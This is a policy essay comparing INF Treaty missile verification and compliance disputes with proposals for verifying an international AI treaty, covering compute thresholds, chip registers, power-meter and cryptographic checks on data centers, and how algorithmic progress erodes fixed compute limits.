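Some technologies are harder to inspect than others whatever the politics. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. When it is low, inspectors need more access. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. When it is high, each visit gives away more, because the same equipment sits beside other secrets. Vaynman and Volpe applied these measures to 24 weapon technologies. The table shows some of their results, with their forecast for AI:

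| Technology | Easy to tell military from civilian? | Widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles, from about 1970 | Yes | No | Several treaties |
| INF-range missiles | Yes | Yes, by armed forces | A ban with inspections that expired |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Biotechnology, from 1953 | No | Yes | A ban with severe verification problems |
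| AI | No | Yes | Forecast: no effective controls |

INF-range missiles were cheaper than intercontinental ones and had more military uses, so inspecting them put more secrets at risk. Vaynman and Volpe think this is why the right to inspect expired after 13 years.

Vaynman and Volpe place biotechnology in what they call the "dead zone", along with cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and modern satellites, and they expect AI to end up there too. Software gives few outward signs of its purpose, so an inspector would need to see a system's inner workings, and governments would fear what else the inspector might learn. Vaynman and Volpe therefore recommend rules on how states behave, which others can observe, rather than limits on what states possess.

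This is a forecast, since AI was not among the 24 technologies studied. The study excluded technologies that only support or improve other weapons. A technology can move between categories. Early satellites were easy to tell apart and had few uses, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967 without inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

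The forecast also concerns controls on military AI, whereas MIRI's draft treaties would ban large training runs for any purpose. Inspectors would need to know only how much compute went into a model, not whether it was meant for a hospital or an army. Coe and Vaynman mention that the great powers could have done something comparable between the world wars by banning all motor vehicles. Nobody would then have had to tell army trucks from civilian ones, but the powers would also have had to give up cars. MIRI's drafters accept a similar sacrifice, so their ban would be easier to inspect than a ban on military AI, but it would be much harder to persuade governments to adopt it.

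Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, places the computers that train the largest models between missile silos and biotechnology in how easily they can be inspected (*Proving the Negative*, 2026). He notes that thousands of advanced chips make up an industrial plant, which needs a lot of power and cooling and relies on a few suppliers. But the same plant may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces.

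### What inspectors could watch

Most of the inspection rules in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* have a close relative in the INF Treaty:

| Object of inspection | Draft AI treaty | INF Treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Declared stock | Register of all chip clusters above 16 H100s within 120 days, updated at least every 90 days | Data on all missiles and launchers, updated every six months |
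| Movements | 14 days' notice before chips move | Notice within 48 hours after a move |
| Factories | Tracking of every AI chip from fabrication to installation | Guards at the gates of one missile factory on each side |
| Scrapping | Destruction of chips under observation | Destruction of missiles under observation |
| Remote sensing | No interference with satellites, no concealment from them | The same |
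| Suspected secret sites | Up to 20 inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours | None |
| Use of permitted equipment | Continuous monitoring of what chips are doing | None |

Inspecting suspected sites fills the gap that let the SS-23s in Eastern Europe go unnoticed. The new international agency could send a team only if it had credible information and a majority vote of its executive council. During the 24-hour wait, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

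These rules would restore some of the advantage of a total ban. Any cluster above the size limit that was missing from the register would be illegal, whatever it was doing, just as a missile without a tag would be under the system Steve Fetter and Richard Garwin proposed. The best chips are also easier to track from the factory than most goods, because few plants can make them.

The approach works only for chips that someone tracks. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of such methods, covers specialized AI chips and leaves open whether people could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement. It also sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which would be serious. For instance, the draft would halt production at any AI chip factory that the agency could not monitor.

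### Two problems the missile inspectors never had

A total ban loses its advantage inside a registered data center, because the same chips can answer customers' questions, run permitted research or train a prohibited model. An inspector who found 100,000 busy H100s there would not know from that alone whether anyone had broken the ban.

Such a site, running at half its peak speed, would also reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under six hours. That is less than 1% of a month, so inspectors would have to account for nearly everything the chips did. Someone who shares MIRI's fears could not be as relaxed about one hidden training run as Paul Nitze could be about a few hidden missiles.

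The missile inspectors had a similar problem with the permitted SS-25 and solved it with a neutron detector, which took a physical reading that experts on both sides could check against an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that no comparable test can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers are trying to work out what goes on inside models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This is another reason for the draft treaties to rely on compute, which can at least be measured.

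The other new problem is that models can be copied. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Although the Soviet Union could show inspectors the wreckage of its missiles, no government could show that it had deleted every copy of a model. Inspectors would therefore need to catch a banned training run before it finished, whereas an illegal missile found after production could still be scrapped.

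### The record of nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors have also had to monitor equipment with both permitted and banned uses. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Baker (2023) reviewed how well they did in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* and was cautiously hopeful about verifying AI treaties.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the nuclear material that states declare. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of this material from a facility under the agency's standard safeguards. But those safeguards were not designed to find secret facilities, and Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built some. Iraq came close to building a bomb before its defeat in the Gulf War exposed the program. Governments then negotiated an "Additional Protocol" that gave the IAEA access to many more places.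 Baker found no known major failure under the stronger system, or under the INF Treaty and its successors.

The clean record of the stronger inspection systems is weaker evidence than it seems, because few states have tried to cheat them. Baker makes this point about the American and Russian treaties, under which neither side is widely thought to have tried to keep far more long-range weapons than it was allowed. The failures are more informative, because in both Iraq and Eastern Europe inspectors did well at declared sites but badly elsewhere, and they depended on national intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

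Baker concludes that if governments prepare, inspecting large-scale AI training could be about as hard as nuclear inspection, which they managed. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and they should set up a limited inspection system early that they can extend later. The IAEA, for example, began with research reactors, moved on to all declared facilities, and started to look for undeclared ones in earnest only in the 1990s. Baker's rough calculations suggest that direct inspection costs for AI need not exceed those of nuclear safeguards, for which the IAEA had about $150 million in 2022.

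The second condition depends on political will, but the first is a technical question, and researchers have since learned more about how hard it is.

### Proving what chips did without revealing secrets

Weapons scientists have worked for years on a similar task, confirming that an object is a nuclear warhead without learning how it is built. In one method from the American national laboratories, an instrument collects sensitive data behind an "information barrier" that hides it from the inspector. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a more restrictive approach, in which the instrument never records a detailed spectrum, only the few neutron counts needed to accept or reject the object.

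For chips, the simplest instrument is a power meter. Every operation uses energy, and a meter on the supply line does not depend on the operator's own hardware or software. But the energy used per operation varies with the type of work, which the operator chooses. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested the method on Nvidia's A100, an older chip than the H100. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. (The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others.) That is an upper bound that a real machine might not reach, but a schedule designed to evade detection hid at least 41%.

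Inspectors with more rights would do much better. In the most restrictive case Kimpson and colleagues considered, where inspectors can rerun the declared work under conditions they have observed, the bound fell to 5.9% of peak capacity. The missile inspectors allowed a much wider margin in their neutron readings, but even 5.9% may be too wide for AI. If the result holds for a site with 100,000 H100s, that share of its capacity could reach 10^24 FLOP in about two days. At a larger site, the same percentage would be more compute, while the treaty limit would stay the same.

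The calculation also assumes that the operator did the declared work, which a power meter cannot show. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that inspectors rerun randomly chosen parts of the work and compare the results with those the operator reported. They would need to rerun only a small part. In an example from *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), an inspector who checks ten of 1,000 blocks of computation has about a 65% chance of finding a bad one if someone has tampered with 100 of them.

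Inspectors are more likely to find a false record if they check a larger random sample. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were. But these checks can only find false records, and an operator who cheats might leave no record at all.

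Their own design deals with part of that problem. It would put a device on every cable between a data center and the outside world, much as the Americans at Votkinsk stood at the gates without entering the plant. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the contents. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator can watch the line to confirm that nothing else is sent. The operator keeps the original data, and the inspectors later pick hashes at random. The operator then has to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspectors. Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other.

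The device is still only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. It would make a banned model hard to smuggle out over the cables, but it would not stop anyone from training the model inside, and it relies on physical guards to keep out other connections, including that pocket-sized drive. It would be more useful against a rival who wants to use the model elsewhere than against MIRI's main fear, since the dangerous system would already exist.

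A third group of methods uses cryptography to prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. These proofs are strong but slow. According to *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), they take hundreds of seconds for each query to a model with billions of parameters. The paper proposes checking random samples of the computation instead, which is faster but gives less certainty.

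*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports tests of a similar compromise. For TinyLlama, a very small language model, proving three requests together took just under two minutes, and checking the proof took 2.5 seconds. The method also ran on a model with 70 billion parameters, but the three samples used there had only a 1.86% chance of catching a single false piece. If someone cheated in the same way a hundred times and each instance were checked, the chance of catching at least one would be about 85%. That might deter a company that regularly cheats its customers, but it offers little protection against someone who needs to cheat only once.

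Those tests concern the use of finished models. Training, which the draft treaties would limit, is harder to verify. According to *Training Witnesses* (2026), some existing certificates of training work only for tiny models, and *OVIG* (2026) concludes that cryptographic proofs take too much computation for routine large-scale training. Both papers use random checks instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes proofs of training as still needing research. It found no prototype for another popular idea, chips that start a large training run only after several governments have signed an approval.

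Baker's first condition has therefore not been met. The methods can already catch careless or repeated cheating at a registered site, and combining them would make cheating harder. But none of these results comes from a full-scale data center whose government was trying to deceive the inspectors. In the meantime, the draft treaty's crude solution is to require that chips be switched off whenever the agency cannot verify what they are doing. This would work, and inspectors could confirm with a power meter that the chips were off. But the amount of AI the world could use would then depend on how good the monitoring was.

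### Whether better monitoring would help

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a method that revealed cheating and nothing else would always make an agreement possible. Daley doubts that anyone can build one for AI, and argues that better monitoring could even leave less room for agreement.

Daley considers a milder treaty than MIRI's, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let monitors follow them. Daley points out that AI can itself analyze the inspection data. It could combine a harmless-looking list of when chips were busy with satellite images, job advertisements and records of power use to reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how fast a country could mobilize its computers. A government also has to worry about what future AI systems might find in data it hands over today.

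If a government restricts access because it fears spying, the other side becomes less certain that it is complying, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use any remaining doubt to demand stricter inspection. Stricter inspection increases the fear of spying, and the cycle repeats. Daley's example is the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, nor could they show that seven inspections were enough and three were too few. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

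The example supports the political half of the argument, since it shows how governments can fail to agree on how much doubt to accept. It doesn't show that better monitoring makes agreement harder, because the difficulty in 1963 was inadequate instruments. The other cases are mostly evidence that better monitoring makes agreement easier. Better satellites helped make the first limits on long-range missiles possible in 1972, after a proposed freeze had failed in 1964. The sensors at Votkinsk made the INF Treaty easier to accept, and the quarrel over the X-ray scanner ended in a compromise.

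The infrared and neutron sensors, however, yielded little that an analyst could combine with other data. Records of chip use are far richer, so Daley's warning is more convincing for monitoring that collects detailed records than for a device that releases only hashes. Daley's own remedy, "filterability", is closer to the hash-only device. It means that the inspected side can verify for itself what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley calls it a conjecture that this could work against a hostile state.

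The missile talks also suggest that reciprocity can slow the cycle, a possibility Daley does not discuss. The United States stopped asking for inspections anywhere at any time once its officials pictured Soviet inspectors in American factories. A state has reason to ask for less access if it must grant the same access in return. This effect is strongest when both sides have similar secrets to lose, and it would be weaker if one of them were well ahead in AI. Daley does acknowledge that a country expecting a lasting advantage from its lead might not want any monitoring.

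An international agency could help by carrying out the inspections, so that neither country's own inspectors would see the raw data. Coe and Vaynman list a trusted third party as one way to ease the conflict between the need to check and the risk of spying, but they also cite the UN inspectors in Iraq as a warning. As a safeguard, the draft treaty would let the inspected country approve the members of each team that visits a suspected site, but this might also slow the inspection.

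Daley proposes that scientists from both countries test the methods together before their governments negotiate, to find out what each method detects and what secrets it reveals. Seismologists in the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades doing this for the detection of nuclear tests, and their work later went into the verification system of the 1996 treaty banning all such tests. Daley thinks an AI group would have to work in much shorter cycles, and suggests it could begin unofficially.

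## Permitted missiles that resembled the banned ones

Even with good monitoring, a ban needs a rule that separates violations from permitted work. The INF Treaty's rule was fairly clear, but each side still accused the other of breaking it. Nearly all the accusations concerned technology that fell just outside the ban but shared engines, airframes or launchers with the banned missiles.

### How the treaty drew the line

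The treaty defined range differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. Under Article VII, in the text that NTI reproduces, the range of a new ballistic missile was the longest distance it had flown in a test. The range of a cruise missile was the distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", whether or not it had ever flown that far. Radar can record a ballistic missile's test flights, but someone had to estimate how far a cruise missile could fly.

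The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains why a cruise missile's range is hard to estimate. The missile can turn in flight or come down early, so a single flight seldom shows how far it could go. Analysts also need to know its weight and how much fuel it holds.

The treaty classified missiles and launchers by type. If one missile of a type had a banned range, every missile of that type was banned. If a launcher had "contained or launched" a particular type of ground-launched missile, all launchers of that type counted as launchers for it. Neither side could therefore exempt a missile by only partly fuelling it, or a launcher by claiming that it had never fired a banned missile. But Article II, the treaty's list of definitions, does not define "type", and several of the later disputes depended on whether two similar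 systems were of the same type.

A good deal of neighboring technology stayed legal:

| What stayed legal | On what condition | Where it mattered later |
|---|---|---|
| Sea- and air-launched missiles of any range | Not for use from the ground | Russia's Kalibr, America's Tomahawk |
| Test flights of those missiles from land | From a fixed launcher at a test site, used only for tests and distinguishable from combat launchers | Russia's 9M729 |
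| Ground-launched ballistic missiles with ranges above 5,500 km | At least one test flight beyond that distance | Russia's RS-26 |
| Rockets that carry other objects for research | Older rocket stages, and no more than 35 fixed launchers | American target missiles |
| Missile-defense interceptors | Developed and tested solely against objects above the earth's surface | American launchers in Romania |
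| Research on banned missiles | No production or flight tests | An American program begun in 2017 |

The negotiators knew about most of these openings. An early Soviet proposal would have covered American sea-launched cruise missiles, but the final treaty left them out. When a senator asked in 1988 whether the Soviet Union could still hit Europe with other weapons, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci agreed that it could retarget its long-range missiles. The treaty removed one way of reaching those targets, from ground launchers that are mobile and easy to hide.

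The permitted missiles improved in the meantime. In October 2015, Russian ships in the Caspian Sea fired Kalibr cruise missiles at targets in Syria, more than 1,500 kilometers away. *Russia Developing 4,500 Kilometer Range Kalibr-M*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites a Russian report of a larger version that would fly about three times as far. Russia could legally build as many ship-launched missiles as it liked, and gain the experience with engines and guidance that a ground-launched version would need.

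The permission for research was less certain. Russia Matters, a Harvard project, notes that the 2017 American research program could be objected to because the parties had promised not to "have" such missiles, and a developer who builds one for study arguably has it.

### Two legal tests and one illegal missile

The United States argued that Russia had developed the 9M729 by combining two things the INF Treaty permitted. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* set out this case for reporters in November 2018. By this account, the Novator design bureau began developing the missile covertly, probably by the mid-2000s, and it closely resembled other cruise missiles Novator was working on. Flight tests began in the late 2000s and were complete by 2015.

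Russia first flew the missile "well over" 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, which would have been legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometers from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range ground missile.

If the same type of missile made both the mobile launches and the long flights, neither excuse works. The mobile launches show that the missile is for use from the ground, so the exemption for naval and air-launched weapons doesn't apply. The long flights show that its range is above 500 kilometers. The type rule then makes every 9M729 illegal, including any that never flew far, and every launcher of the type that fired it.

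This also explains why the United States took years to reach its finding. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, told Congress in 2015 that American officials had known about the tests since 2008. They had no reason at first to think the missile was illegal, because Russia could have been developing it for ships or aircraft. They concluded that it was ground-launched only later in the series of tests.

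So the charge depends on the missile being the same in both sets of tests, and the United States has never published the data to show this. Coats said that Russia probably expected its parallel work on legal missiles, tested from the same site, to provide cover. That is plausible, but an honest analyst could also confuse two similar missiles tested from one site. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, claimed that Washington had made this kind of mistake. According to The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims*, he said that Washington had the dates of the tests wrong and was mistaken about the launchers.

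### Russia's reply and what outsiders can check

Russia gave its technical answer in January 2019, at a briefing for journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveyevsky, who commanded the army's missile and artillery forces, presented the 9M729 as an improved version of the 9M728, a permitted cruise missile. According to the state news agency TASS, the 9M729 had a more powerful warhead and a more accurate control system, which made it longer and heavier and so reduced its range by 10 kilometers, to 480. It also needed a new launcher, which held four missiles instead of two, TASS reported in *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*.

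Matveyevsky said Russia had confirmed the missile's 480-kilometer range during an exercise in September 2017. But a flight of that distance shows only that the missile can go at least that far, and the treaty's limit applied to how far it could go on a full tank. Matveyevsky also said that no ground-to-ground missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had flown beyond the limit. His table of launches left out naval missiles, so it would not have included the long flights if Russia had classed them as naval tests. The audience saw the missile's canister and a diagram, but not the missile.

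The missile's dimensions allow a rough check of its range. In The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann uses a drawing published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, which gives a length of 6.73 meters and a diameter of 51.3 centimeters. He estimates that a body of that size has room for 433 liters of fuel, or about 407 kilograms. The engine used in the Kalibr family would burn around 188 kilograms an hour at a cruising speed of 800 kilometers an hour, so the missile could fly for a little over two hours and cover about 1,700 kilometers. On these figures, a missile limited to 480 kilometers would carry only 113 kilograms of fuel, little more than a quarter of what fits.

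The engine, the type of fuel and the share of the body taken up by tanks are all assumptions, but they would have to be badly wrong to bring the 9M729's range under 500 kilometers. However, the same method also puts the 9M728, which nobody complained about, over the limit. The 9M728 is 53 centimeters shorter, and even if all of the 9M729's extra length held fuel, the 9M728 would have a range of some 1,300 kilometers. Hoffmann accepts that the 9M728 may have been illegal too, but American officials said specifically that it was not the missile they were accusing Russia of building. Their case must have rested mainly on the flights they had tracked, which outsiders cannot examine.

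The often-quoted range of 2,500 kilometers for the 9M729 is less well supported than it seems. CSIS's *9M729 (SSC-8)* takes the figure from a June 2017 US Air Force intelligence report, but notes that a corrected edition of the report removed the ground-launched version.

Better evidence has come from the war in Ukraine. Russia fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times between August and October 2025, according to a senior Ukrainian official cited in Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). One missile struck a house in Lapaiivka, near Lviv, on 5 October, and fragments from the attack were marked 9M729. Ukraine's prosecutors said it flew more than 1,200 kilometers. The village is over 600 kilometers from Russia, so even without that figure, a missile fired from Russian soil must have exceeded the old limit. Reuters' *Images suggest Russia deployed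 9M729 in Ukraine* (2026) reported that Jeffrey Lewis, a missile specialist at Middlebury College, and analysts at the defense intelligence company Janes both judged that photographs of debris from several strikes probably showed the 9M729. Reuters could not verify where or when the photographs were taken. *Ukraine* (Bossi, 2026) describes what appears to be more 9M729 wreckage from strikes on Kyiv in late May 2026.

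This evidence doesn't prove what Russia tested before 2015, because Novator could in principle have enlarged the tank after the treaty ended, when doing so was legal. But it would be odd for Russia to keep the same name for a missile with two or three times the range, so the simplest explanation is that the 9M729 could always fly this far. Russia has not conceded this. Days after the treaty ended, Ryabkov repeated that Russia had neither designed nor tested the missile for the forbidden range, according to Interfax's *Russia stayed committed to INF Treaty, never tested 9M729 on forbidden range*.

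### Target missiles

Two of Russia's complaints about American weapons were older than the American charge about the 9M729. *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, a commentary by the Russian arms control analyst Stefanovich, dates the complaint about target missiles to 1999 and the one about armed drones to 2001. These dates count against the American view that Moscow invented the complaints to deflect attention from the 9M729, though they don't show that the complaints were correct.

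The United States needs target missiles to test its missile defenses. One of these targets, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II intercontinental missiles and flew about 1,000 kilometers. Russia argued that the Hera had the characteristics of a banned missile and often flew the full course from launch to impact, as a weapon would. *A Russian View* (2019), published by CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland, makes the same complaint about two other targets, the LRALT and the MRT.

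The treaty text does not support Russia's objection. It allowed such rockets if their stages were of a type that existed in 1988 and did not come from the banned missiles, and if they flew only to test something else. The launchers had to be fixed, above ground and at declared research sites. Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) reproduces a statement in which the State Department said it had met all these conditions. The ban also applied only to missiles tested "for weapon delivery", and the targets had not been tested that way because they never carried warheads.

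Russia's underlying worry was more reasonable, because a country that regularly builds and launches rockets of this range keeps much of the skill needed to build the banned missiles. Stefanovich suggests that a ballistic missile the United States tested in late 2019 may have used motors similar to those of the targets, but adds that nobody has reliably confirmed it.

### Armed drones

The complaint about drones had a stronger basis in the treaty's wording. The treaty defined a cruise missile as any "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" held up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and it banned ground-launched ones of the relevant range that were used to deliver weapons. An American Predator or Reaper drone has no one on board, flies on wings, takes off from the ground and delivers weapons. Stefanovich adds that the Russian text of the treaty fits drones especially well.

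The State Department replied that "missile" means something that flies one way, whereas these drones come back. Most people use the word that way, but the definition does not require a one-way flight. The Congressional Research Service adds that a drone has a pilot on the ground and so may not be "unmanned", but this argument seems strained.

The American position fits the treaty's purpose better. A drone that returns to a runway works much more like an aircraft, which the treaty did not restrict, than like the cruise missiles that the two sides destroyed. Russia was also developing its own armed drones. Both governments were applying a sentence written in 1987 by negotiators who had not been thinking about such drones.

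Technology has since made the American distinction outdated too. A drone that takes off from the ground, flies more than 500 kilometers and destroys itself on its target would be a banned cruise missile under either government's reading. Hoffmann estimates that Russia makes 24,000 to 30,000 such drones, called Geran-2s, every year. If the treaty were still in force, they would be the most numerous weapons at issue, though nobody mentioned them in the original quarrel.

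### The launchers in Romania

The Mk 41 is a set of vertical launch tubes that the US Navy uses on ships. The tubes can hold interceptors, which shoot down missiles, or Tomahawk cruise missiles, which attack targets on land. In May 2016, a base at Deveselu in Romania began operating with a land version, loaded with interceptors, as part of the Aegis Ashore missile-defense system. TASS reported that Ryabkov called this a "direct and flagrant breach" because the launchers could fire Tomahawks from the ground.

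The legal answer depends on a circular definition. The treaty banned launchers for ground-launched cruise missiles, but a Tomahawk fired from a ship counts as sea-launched. The launcher in Romania would therefore become illegal only once it, or another of its type, had held or fired a cruise missile on land. As FAS points out, that never happened while the treaty was in force, so the Mk 41 did not violate it. Russia's complaint was about what the launcher could do, but the treaty applied that test only to cruise missiles and classified launchers by how they had been used.

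American officials said that the Romanian launcher could not fire Tomahawks in any case. It shared some structural parts with the naval version but lacked the necessary software, fire-control hardware and support equipment. But an outsider can't see whether software is missing, and FAS observes that without some way to look inside the system, Russia had only an American promise to go on. Earlier arms control agreements had sometimes dealt with this problem by requiring weapons with different purposes to look different in ways tied to their function, but the INF Treaty had no such rule for launchers like these.

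On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from San Nicolas Island in California. It flew more than 500 kilometers and hit its target, according to DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test* (2019). The missile was a version of the Tomahawk, and the launcher was an Mk 41, which Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile* describes as the launcher used in Romania in a different configuration. The Pentagon insisted that the Romanian system was different and could not fire a Tomahawk, according to Washington Free Beacon's *U.S. Tests First Ground-Launched Cruise Missile Since INF Withdrawal*.

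The test proved that an Mk 41 on land can fire a Tomahawk, and Stefanovich thinks it appears to have validated Russia's concern. But it did not show whether the launchers in Romania could have done so without new equipment, or how long the conversion would take. If the test had taken place three weeks earlier, every launcher "of that type" would have been illegal, and the two governments would have had to argue about whether the Romanian launchers were of that type.

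### The RS-26

Russia made use of the treaty's upper range limit with the RS-26, a mobile ballistic missile. After a failed first test in 2011, the missile flew about 5,800 kilometers in May 2012, from Plesetsk in northern Russia to the Kamchatka peninsula, which was about 300 kilometers beyond the banned range. The next two flights, in October 2012 and June 2013, covered only about 2,000 kilometers. NSRI, a research institute at the University of Nebraska, counts four of these shorter flights and presumes that Russia made the long one to qualify the missile as intercontinental.

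This was legal on the usual reading of the treaty, and American officials had anticipated it. Senators asked in 1988 whether the Soviet Union could build something like the SS-20, fly it once beyond 5,500 kilometers, and then test it at shorter ranges. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator, replied that a single flight beyond the limit would put a missile outside the treaty. The State Department later qualified his answer in a letter, saying that if the long flight used a different configuration from the others, such as a lighter load of warheads, the missile might count as a new type and fall under the ban. The letter did not indicate whether Moscow agreed.

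That qualification matters because the RS-26 may have carried one warhead on its long flight and several on a later, shorter one. The short flights may also have had an innocent purpose. They ended at Sary-Shagan in Kazakhstan, where Russia tests its missile-defense radars, and Russia had fired older intercontinental missiles along the same route to study how to get past defenses. The United States never declared the RS-26 a violation. NSRI thinks the Oreshnik, the intermediate-range missile Russia has fired at Ukraine since the treaty ended, may be a variant of the RS-26 or of a related design.

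The same rule left a loophole at the treaty's lower limit of 500 kilometers. Hoffmann argues that the 9M723, a Russian ballistic missile, can almost certainly fly farther than that, particularly with a light nuclear warhead. Russia originally tested it below that distance, so it counted as short-range under the treaty. A rule based on test flights is easy to check, but it lets a country decide how its missile is classed by choosing how far to fly it in tests.

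### Which gaps the drafters left

The RS-26 problem came from how the treaty was drafted. Glitman's testimony shows that the American side understood the gap before the treaty took effect. A rule banning any missile that flew mostly at intermediate range would have narrowed that gap. The dispute over target missiles also arose from something the treaty deliberately permitted, but in that case the text was detailed enough to give a fairly clear answer.

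The problem with drones arose from later technology. A drafter in 1987 could have written "one-way" into the definition, but would have had to foresee a reason to. The problem with the Mk 41 arose only partly from later technology. Tomahawks and ship launchers were already familiar in 1987, but a land base for interceptors that used a naval launcher was new. A general rule that permitted launchers must look different from banned ones would have helped, and drafters could have written it without predicting Aegis Ashore.

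If the American account is right, the 9M729 violated the treaty's text rather than exploiting a gap in it. The exemption for naval tests gave Russia a way to hide the violation, and years of lawful work on similar missiles made it easier to hide. The drafters could have banned testing long-range cruise missiles from land, which would have forced both navies to test at sea, at greater cost. Eliminating the similar missiles would have meant banning sea- and air-launched cruise missiles too, and the United States did not want to give up the Tomahawk.

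## Defining the AI that is banned

Range worked as a legal limit because its meaning stayed the same as missiles improved. A missile with a 2,000-kilometer range could reach the same cities in 2018 as in 1988, so better engines gave nobody a reason to revise the 500-kilometer limit. Range also closely matched the threat each side feared, and analysts could estimate it before anyone used the missile in a war.

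No measure of AI has all these advantages. Negotiators could define a banned model by the compute used to build it, by what it can do, or by what people do with it.

### Three kinds of line

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* needs several definitions to make its compute threshold work. Chips can do arithmetic in number formats of different lengths, so the draft counts either the actual operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher. It defines training as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including later fine-tuning. Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government would have to send the new agency the training code and an estimate of the total FLOP. If the agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days, the run could go ahead.

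Testers can test copies of a model saved partway through training against a capability threshold, but by then the developer has spent much of the money and may already have a model that the treaty forbids.

A ban on named uses or behaviors applies once a model is running. It isn't strictly a category ban, since the model itself stays legal. It could prohibit using a permitted model to design a pathogen, or letting the model develop its own successors unsupervised. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, argues that the world must avoid such "recursive self-improvement without human oversight" (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

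| | Compute threshold | Capability threshold | Ban on uses or behaviors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | Operations used in training | Results on tests | What a system does, and for whom |
| When | Before and during training | Late in training or afterwards | While the system is running |
| By whom | The developer, with inspectors checking chips and hours | The developer, a government institute or outside testers | The operator, or investigators who can see its records |
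| Lawful activity just beyond the line | Smaller training runs, and heavy use of existing models | Models that score just under the limit | The same model doing other work |

### How a compute threshold ages

A fixed limit on training compute becomes less restrictive as methods and data improve. If the compute needed for a given result halves every h months, then after t months a training run at the limit can achieve what would have taken 2^(t/h) times as much compute at the start. After two years, that multiple is 8 if the halving time is eight months and 64 if it is four months.

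*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes eight months as a widely used estimate from 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists it alongside two estimates from 2025, which imply six months and seven and a half months.

More recent estimates show a faster decline. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review by the research organization Epoch AI, gives a best guess that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI's technical governance team, compares models' training compute with their test scores and estimates a sixtyfold yearly decline with one method of averaging and a sixteenfold decline with another.

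| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | What a fixed limit buys after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 figure | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 8 times as much |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2-fold | 12 months | 4 times |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 100 times |
| Epoch AI, high end | 50-fold | 2.1 months | 2,500 times |
| *Catch-Up*, median | 16-fold | 3 months | about 260 times |
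| *Catch-Up*, weighted average | 60-fold | 2 months | about 3,600 times |

By Epoch AI's best guess, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP when a treaty begins would take 10^22 FLOP two years later. At the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues used, the same drop would take a little over four years.

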